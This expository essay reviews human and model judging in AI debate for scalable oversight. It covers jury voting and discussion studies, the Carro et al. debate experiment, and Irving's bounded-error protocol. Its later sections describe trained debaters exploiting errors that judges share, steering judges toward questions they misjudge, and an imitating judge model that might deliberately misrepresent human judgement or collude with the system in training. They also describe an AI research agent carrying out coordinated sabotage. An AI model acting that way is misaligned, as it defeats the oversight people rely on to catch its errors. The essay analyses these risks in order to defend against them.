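If no single judge is good enough, several might be. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than its members under certain conditions. There are two possible answers, each judge is right with the same probability *p* above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority of an odd number *n* of judges is then right with probability

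Σ C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. With seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly four are right is 35 × 0.6<sup>4</sup> × 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 29%. The chances for five, six and seven are 26%, 13% and 3%. Together they come to 71%, and adding more judges brings the total as close to 100% as one likes.

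Now suppose the judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. The average is still 60%:

| | One judge | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 71% | 98% |
| Right 90% of the time (half the questions) | 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Right 30% of the time (the other half) | 30% | 13% | 0% |
| Average over both halves | 60% | 56% | 50% |

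In the second case, voting lowers overall accuracy. It makes a likely mistake nearly certain on half the questions and can improve accuracy only slightly on the other half. Irving and Askell point out that the theorem also turns weakly bad judgements into worse ones.

A developer who knows only that the judges average 60% can't tell which case applies, but how often the judges agree is a clue. If two judges each have a 60% chance of being right on every question, they will agree on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²). In the second case, they will agree on 70%. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, but here the judges who agree more are the ones whom voting can't help. To be sure which case applies, the developer has to test the judges on questions with known answers and look for ones that most of them get wrong.

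### When discussion helps

Voting counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. If one judge has noticed a decisive point, the others could learn it by talking.

The clearest success is on a logic puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

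David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to college students in 1998. Only 9% of 32 individuals solved it, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it alone, a majority vote in a group of five would be right less than 1% of the time. Even if every group had adopted the answer of any member who could already solve it, only about 40% would have succeeded, so many groups must have worked out the answer together.

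Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning evolved so that people could persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. In their account, people are therefore biased and lazy when they produce arguments for their own side, but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two of the choice blindness researchers supports this. They gave people's own arguments back to them as if another participant had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice that the argument was their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

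If Mercier and Sperber are right, debate gives judges the task people do best, which is evaluating arguments. But they expect discussion to work when people disagree and all want the right answer, whereas debaters want to win. The card puzzle is also unusual because anyone can check the answer once someone explains it. A judge can't check in the same way whether an experiment is relevant.

Discussion can help without such a proof if people know how far to trust themselves. In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people which of two displays contained a slightly brighter pattern, and let them talk when they disagreed. The results fitted a formula in which two people with sensitivities *a* and *b* (how well each can detect the difference) have a joint sensitivity of (*a* + *b*)/√2. Two equally good observers are therefore about 41% better together. Sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 give a joint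 sensitivity of 1.27, but 1 and 0.3 give only 0.92, which is worse than the better observer alone. Very unequal pairs did worse because each person treated the other's confidence as being as informative as their own. This is a reason against putting one superjudge in a panel with several poor ones, and against having a person talk a question over with a much more capable AI system.

Asher Koriat found in 2012 that pairs could do about as well without talking, by taking the more confident person's answer. But on questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was usually wrong, so this method fails on the same questions as majority voting.

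A minute's discussion can improve estimates of quantities more than adding thousands of people. In 2018, Joaquín Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. The groups did not talk to each other, so a bad argument in one could not spread to the rest. UK AISI cites this result in asking whether raters should discuss AI outputs before scoring them. Discussion has less room to improve yes-or-no verdicts in this way, because groups can't compromise on an answer in between.

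### An experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested individual judges, voting and discussion in the same project. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Participants first said what they believed about the subject in general. The researchers put roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about this in each condition. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again.

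Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played all the debaters and consultants. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had to make every argument fit a general position on the subject. In one debate, the honest side argued that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s had restricted an existing market, and cited Concorde. The other side, which had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

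| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the gain in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028). In that group of 92 judges, 19 switched to the right answer after debate and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, the largest increase of any single-judge group.

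The people who read a debate started ten points lower than those who questioned a consultant, before either group had seen anything. A group that starts mostly wrong has more mistakes to correct, so it will tend to improve even if people switch answers at random. Here, 23 of the 92 judges changed their answer. If the same number had switched regardless of whether they started out right, the group would have gained about four points. It gained 16, so random switching explains roughly a quarter of the improvement.

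The final scores are less impressive than the gain. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, at least 57.6% of them would be right about one time in eleven. The debate group finished nine points above the consultancy group, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Debate fairly clearly moved people in the right direction, but it is less clear that it made them good judges. People who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right after every kind of debate.

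That score is low given what some of the liars had to defend. Denying that Concorde worked, for example, should be harder than hiding a mistake in a proof. But judges had no verified quotations and were not allowed to look anything up, so they had to rely on what the debaters told them. Judges did much better in the experiments on hidden stories, where software marked the genuine quotations.

The answer key is another weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements and no expert checked them. For example, the general statement about bioprinting marked true is that it has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Scientists have printed tissues and simple structures, but not a heart or kidney that a surgeon could transplant, so a well-informed person might reasonably choose the statement marked false.

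Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related claims, but their evidence for this is weak. People did about as well (58.4%, compared with 57.6%) when the final question was about a different claim from the one debated, though the 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

### Voting after a debate

The highest human score came from weighted voting, which gives more weight to the votes of more confident judges. One judge who is 95% sure can outvote two who are each 40% sure. With this method, groups of three were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, compared with 43.1% and 62.5% with a simple majority.

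Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate in three of the experiments, and calculated how each group would have voted. This is a fair way to study independent votes, since real voters would not have spoken to each other either. But the result is not a separate confirmation that debate works, because it uses many of the same verdicts.

The gain of about 19 points also overstates what voting adds. The individual members of these groups gained 13 points. Some of the difference arose because people were wrong slightly more often than right before the debate, and a majority vote makes such a group less accurate. After the debate they were right more often than wrong, so voting raised their accuracy.

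In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges with that accuracy should reach 63% by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups scored. Voting therefore seems to have added only about four percentage points, as the formula predicts. Weighted voting had an even smaller advantage over simple voting, with 47 groups correct against 45.

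More confident judges still tended to be more accurate, as in Khan and colleagues' debates. Across two of the experiments, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% confidence increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the verdicts.

Discussion did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Six then switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, which left accuracy at 62%, but average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Talking with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements, raised people's accuracy from 54% to 57%, which was not significant.

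This is compatible with the earlier research. Moshman and Geil's groups could check the answer once somebody explained it, and the members of Navajas's groups knew different things. These judges had all read the same debate about an unfamiliar subject, so most had nothing new to tell each other. Discussion might help more if each judge had first questioned the debaters separately or checked different evidence.

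### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiments with language models as judges. All were weaker than the debaters by the usual benchmarks, but most already knew the answers:

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
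| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, a small open model, were significant. Much of Gemma's sharp drop in accuracy came from the order of the arguments. It was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 27% when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, had the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when tested with beliefs written into its instructions.

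In these results, people improved more than the models did, but they also had more room to improve, since a judge that starts at 93% can't gain 16 points. Most of the models still finished far above the people, so the results don't show that people are better judges than models.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had been given, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% with the true belief and lowering it from 13% to 8% with the false one. Among people with a false belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Other models' results with the false belief varied, with Gemini 2.5 Pro improving from 4% to 20% and GPT-5.2 falling from 17% to 6%. But the instructions told models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave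 strong reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be following the first instruction, so it is a doubtful substitute for a mistaken person.

Panels of models had similar trouble. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voting after a debate were right 54% of the time, not significantly more often than before the debate, and seven copies did no better. Making three copies discuss the case until they agreed reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong.

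Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels, whose seven judges came from five models and had different personas, while accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of one model. Carro and colleagues caution that they changed the models and the personas together, so either could be responsible. The mixed panels were also more accurate before the debate, which suggests that some of their members were better informed. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels, the arrangement to which the jury theorem applies.

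### Juries and judge hacking

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata proposed juries in 2026 as a defence against judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, but predict that adding members will not remove a bias that all the jurors share.

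A worked example shows why diversity might matter more against a trained debater than on ordinary questions. Suppose there are three kinds of misleading argument and three kinds of judge, and each argument works on one kind of judge. A judge is right 30% of the time against the argument that works on them and 75% of the time against the other two, which averages 60%. A jury of nine then does as follows:

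| Jury of nine | Average over the three arguments | Against the debater's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| All the same kind | 67% | 10% |
| Three of each kind | 76% | 76% |

On average, the mixed jury is only nine points better. But a debater rewarded for winning will not use the three arguments equally. Against a uniform jury, it will learn to use the one that works, and the jury will be right one time in ten. Against the mixed jury, every argument fails on six of the nine judges, so none works better than the others.

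The benefit of a mixed jury depends on its members making different mistakes. If one trick fools all of them, the mixed jury is also right only 10% of the time. Differences in age, nationality and profession help only to the extent that they come with different errors, and some errors may be common to nearly everyone. Anchoring affected experienced magistrates as well as students in psychology laboratories, so a jury of magistrates and students might all be swayed by the first number they are given.

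A debater may also combine tricks. An argument that exploits two of the three weaknesses at once works on six of the nine judges, and the jury is then right only 36% of the time. Training a debater against the whole jury would reward such combinations. The defence works only if most of the jury resists every argument the debater could learn to make. This is a much stronger requirement than having varied judges, or even judges whose errors vary on a test set.

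Developers could partly check whether judges make the same mistakes by showing candidates the same misleading arguments and recording who falls for which. They could then choose a jury whose members are rarely fooled by the same argument, even if some of them score lower individually. This conflicts with selecting judges for agreement, and partly with selecting the most accurate ones. If all the superjudges learned from the same course, they might also have the same gaps.

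A person and an AI model may differ more than two people do. Carro and colleagues cite work by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts, who found in 2025 that mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people's answers were more varied and the models' were individually more accurate. Those groups were not judging debates, however. The jury example also assumes that members vote independently, and a person who can see the models' votes may defer to them. Collecting the human verdicts first would avoid this.

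None of the juries in the experiment by Carro and colleagues faced a debater trained to beat them, so the results correspond at best to the average column in the table. Juries also take more human time. If that time is fixed, collecting nine verdicts on each debate means judging a ninth as many debates, and if the judges' errors are random, training on more debates with one verdict each may work just as well. The case for having nine people judge one debate is strongest where a debater can gain from finding a mistake the judges share.

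## Protocols that assume a bounded rate of human error

Even a well-chosen jury will get some questions wrong. Some theorists therefore assume a limit on human error and look for debate rules that give correct results within that limit. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes one such limit and a protocol to go with it.

### The person as an oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle answers questions, but nobody can inspect how it works. The theory of debate treats people as oracles. Irving writes the human oracle as H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, people might answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time when asked whether a certain study has a clear flaw. H maps the question to these two probabilities.

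M is a procedure that consults human judgement, H. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher's plan for finding out whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher would search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement, so each such decision is a query to H. For debate in general, M is a tree of every possible argument and counterargument, too large to run in practice, in which a person judges the end of every branch.

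Debate is meant to get M's answer without running M. In the simplest protocol, Alice carries out the plan herself and predicts what people would answer at each query. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. If Alice predicts that 90% of people would answer "yes" and Bob disputes this, the judge can ask H the question several times to see whether her figure is about right.

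An honest Alice in this model predicts what people would answer, which isn't always the truth. A perfect debate therefore reproduces M's answer, including the effects of any human mistakes.

### What "M(H) is safe" requires

M(H) is the result of running M with people's answers. The theory assumes that this result is safe, so debate only has to reproduce it efficiently. In a separate comment, Irving points out that systematic bias can make this assumption false, in which case it doesn't matter how well debate training works.

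For M(H) to be safe, M has to cope with both random and systematic error. M can handle random error by repeating a question often enough, but systematic error requires a different question. For example, if people always overlook the students who dropped out of a study, M could instead use questions about how many students started and how many sat the exam, but only if its designer had anticipated the problem. Irving considers handling both kinds of error a lot to require of M.

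He therefore starts with a less demanding procedure, N, which would be safe if people made no errors or only random ones. To compensate, he adds an assumption about people, claim G, which is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones. If μ is a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, people misjudge at most 1,000 of them. Developers can deal separately with any questions they know people misjudge.

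"Wrong" implies that there is a right answer, so Claim G doesn't apply to questions on which people disagree only because their values differ. UK AISI similarly assumes in its research agenda that an output's quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately.

### Letting Bob overrule people

In Irving's protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob has an extra power:

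1. He chooses a rule, R, that marks some questions for rejection.
2. If the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
3. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

Suppose the statement is false, and Alice's argument looks sound only because people misjudge some of the questions it depends on. By claim G, the misjudged questions make up at most a fraction ε of the total, so Bob is allowed to mark all of them and give the right answers. N then runs without human errors, and Alice loses.

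Bob can also abuse this power by overruling correct human answers. Even if the statement is true, Alice wins only if her argument survives his changes. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument robust to a fraction ε of errors.

Some arguments are much more robust than others. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If 66 out of 99 papers do, Bob has to change 17 answers to overturn the majority. If only 50 do, he has to change one. Alice's defeat therefore doesn't show that her statement is false. She might also lose a second debate in which she defended the opposite statement.

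Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob can then use only rules he can describe efficiently. He thinks something meaningful would still hold, but he isn't confident.

### A saved copy of Bob

R has to cover every question the debate might ask, so it is far too long to write down. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination, in which the system saves copies of the debaters:

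1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
3. Developers draw sample questions from μ and ask Cliff whether he would reject each one. The system restores him to his saved state every time.
4. If Cliff doesn't reject too many, the debate goes ahead. Bob may change the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff has no record of how the debate went, so he can't reject a question just because the answer turned out badly for Bob. Alice can also work out what he will reject and plan around it. The test in the third step requires no human judgement. With ε at 0.1%, Cliff should reject about ten or fewer of 10,000 sample questions. If his rejection rate were ten times the limit, he would reject about 100.

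The drawback is that an honest Cliff must work out in advance which questions people would misjudge. Irving would like to build Cliff up gradually during the debate, but he doesn't know how, because different branches of the argument can contain some of the same questions.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

The protocol's main difficulty is deciding which questions μ should contain. Suppose again that people misjudge 1,000 out of a million ordinary questions. If debaters asked 50 of these million at random, there would be about a 5% chance that people would misjudge at least one. But trained debaters don't ask at random, and if they pick all 50 from the 1,000 that people misjudge, people get every one wrong, while their error rate on ordinary questions is still 0.1%.

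Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach people once the debaters are trained. He concludes that a low error rate on the natural distribution is not enough for safety. Trained debaters may steer people towards questions they judge wrongly, and they don't need to plan this, since training reinforces whatever wins.

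Suppose Bob's limit applies to ordinary questions. If an honest Bob can recognise the 1,000 misjudged questions, he is allowed to mark them all, including the 50 in this debate, so steering no longer helps a dishonest Alice. But a dishonest Bob can also mark the 50 questions that an honest Alice's argument depends on, using only a twentieth of his allowance. Her argument then fails because it has lost every answer it needs.

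In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai gave a similar example, a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can reject all the relevant ones. Dai asked whether this assumes that Bob chooses R after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, Bob does choose R afterwards, because the system saves Cliff after the question is known.

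Making Bob choose earlier would help, because a dishonest Bob would have to guess which questions would matter. An honest Bob could in principle still mark the questions people misjudge before he knew the topic, since people misjudge the same ones whatever the debate is about, but he would have even more to work out in advance. And if all the debates were about AI research, and fewer than one in a thousand ordinary questions were, a dishonest Bob could mark every question in the field.

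Developers could instead apply the limit to the induced distribution. If 10,000 debates ask 50 different questions each, Bob may mark 500 of the 500,000. If he has to choose them before the debates begin, he can overrule every answer in at most ten debates, or one answer in each of 500 debates. An honest Alice would still win most of the time. Developers can also learn this distribution by observing what trained debaters ask, while the natural distribution may be hard to determine.

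However, claim G is much harder to believe for questions that training has selected. If people misjudge 5% of these 500,000 questions, they give 25,000 wrong answers, and Bob is allowed to correct only 500. Raising ε to 5% would let him correct them all, but an honest Alice would then need arguments that still hold when 25,000 answers are changed.

### Measuring ε without an answer key

Dai also asked how developers could choose ε, since many of the questions they would want people to judge have no answer key. Irving's first reply was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. If developers know μ, they can compare ordinary judges with such teams on questions drawn from it.

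To be 95% confident that judges are wrong less than 0.1% of the time, developers would need to see them answer about 3,000 questions in a row without a mistake. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Even if the researchers had picked these two beforehand, 36 correct verdicts would show only that their error rate was probably below 8%.

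The expert teams would also have to be extremely accurate. If they were wrong on 1% of questions, their mistakes alone would cause about 30 disagreements in 3,000 questions. Where experts share a misconception with ordinary judges, the two groups would agree and the comparison would show no error. Developers who measured ε on the induced distribution would have to repeat the test whenever further training changed what the debaters asked.

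Known error rates are far above 0.1%. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were wrong in 12% of debates. About 4% of those mistakes were slips in which the judge had meant to pick the other answer. These slips alone affected about 0.5% of verdicts, five times the limit in the example. Asking three people would remove nearly all of these slips, but not the mistakes that judges share. These figures are for verdicts on whole debates, though, and the small questions at the end of a recursive debate should be easier.

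Irving's other reply was that developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". The procedure measures how much error useful arguments can tolerate, but not how much error people make. If the arguments can tolerate an error rate of 2% and people's error rate is 4%, the procedure would not reveal the problem.

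Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A single ε does not capture these differences, although a developer could choose a μ that covers the conditions under which people judge as well as the questions.

### Arguments that tolerate mistakes

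The protocol is useful only for questions that have robust arguments, and Dai asked what kinds of question these are. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines robustness without choosing μ. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers it uses are changed. This is a fraction of the queries the computation makes, not of a wider population of questions.

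Chen and colleagues prove that for robust computations, a single AI system can convince a checker without an opponent. A dishonest system has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers to change the output, so the checker can look at a random sample. If ε is 1%, checking 300 answers catches the system at least 95% of the time. But people's mistakes count towards the same ε. If people are wrong on 0.4% of the answers, the system may need to falsify only another 0.6%, and catching it equally often takes about 500 checks.

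Chen and colleagues argue that if a few human mistakes could change a result, the result wouldn't mean much anyway. They suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Of these, only rewording might avoid errors that people share.

Li and colleagues build robustness into the rules of a debate:

1. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true.
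2. Bob checks how easily errors in a few parts could overturn the claim. If it is too easy, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise he picks a part at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion.
4. They repeat this until the part is small enough for a person to judge. Alice wins if the person agrees with her about it.

Bob can choose parts at random, without knowing which are false. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so a random choice from the 66 finds one of these at least a quarter of the time. This is the limit on sensitivity that prover-estimator debate needs, with ρ equal to 4. After five such divisions, Bob has at least a one in 1,024 chance of ending on a false part. About 3,070 runs would catch Alice with 95% probability, whereas checking every part of every part would take 9.5 billion judgements.

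However, the proof assumes that the person's final answer is correct. If everyone misjudges a certain kind of part of an argument, Alice can win by relying on parts of that kind. Requiring robust arguments limits the damage from a few such errors but doesn't reveal them.

### How many human judgements a debate needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) arrive at a much smaller number in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a verifier must read, from the debate and the input together, to reach the right verdict. For every problem that efficient debate can settle, this number grows only logarithmically with the input's length. They give a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input.

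Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are 1,048,576 steps, the verifier reads 20 bits to find out which step Bob means, and three more for that step's result and its two inputs. The paper shows that the verifier never needs to read more than log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a computation with *s* steps.

Twenty of these bits only identify a step, about which the verifier then makes one judgement, so the bits should not be counted as human judgements. The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the total would change if the protocol also required asking people about their values.

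Li and colleagues' protocol needs many more human judgements because its Bob may be unable to find the faulty step and has to search for it. They also prove that no protocol that treats people as a black box can do much better. If the argument divides *d* times with sensitivity ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> queries to human judgement, or roughly a thousand in the five-division example.

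When people judge only one step of a debate, that judgement also matters more. Suppose Alice correctly writes out a million steps and people would misjudge 1,000 of them. A dishonest Bob can win by finding just one of those 1,000. Alice can protect herself by writing what people would answer instead of what is true, but her computation then contains 1,000 wrong answers.

### What a safety case would have to show about people

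A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. Developers train it through debate and keep training it during use. The questions exclude value judgements, which avoids some of the disagreements that claim G can't handle.

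The case requires a limit on systematic error in the judgements used in training, both people's and those of the model that imitates them, since this model judges most of the debates. The two errors can add up, so if people are wrong on 2% of questions and the model departs from their answers on 3%, the model may be wrong on as many as 5%. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

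Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether people's error is small enough by running trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers know the answers. For other subjects, researchers could at least check whether judges show known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over, that judges may have unknown biases, and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. They also suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge, which would deal with errors that researchers know to expect.

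Their main worry about the imitating model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They suggest testing whether it can deceive in this way, but don't know whether such tests would be convincing for a very capable model. An honest model could also imitate people poorly. Carro and colleagues found that debates which corrected people's mistakes did not help most weaker models.

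The case allows for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Buhl and colleagues argue that it does so in at most a small fraction of its actions, and that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than this allows. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would make about ten mistakes on average. Because nobody can tell where human judgement fails, they assume that each of these ten does as much harm as possible and that the agent coordinates them. But if people systematically approve one kind of sabotage, training may not keep the rate anywhere near 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.
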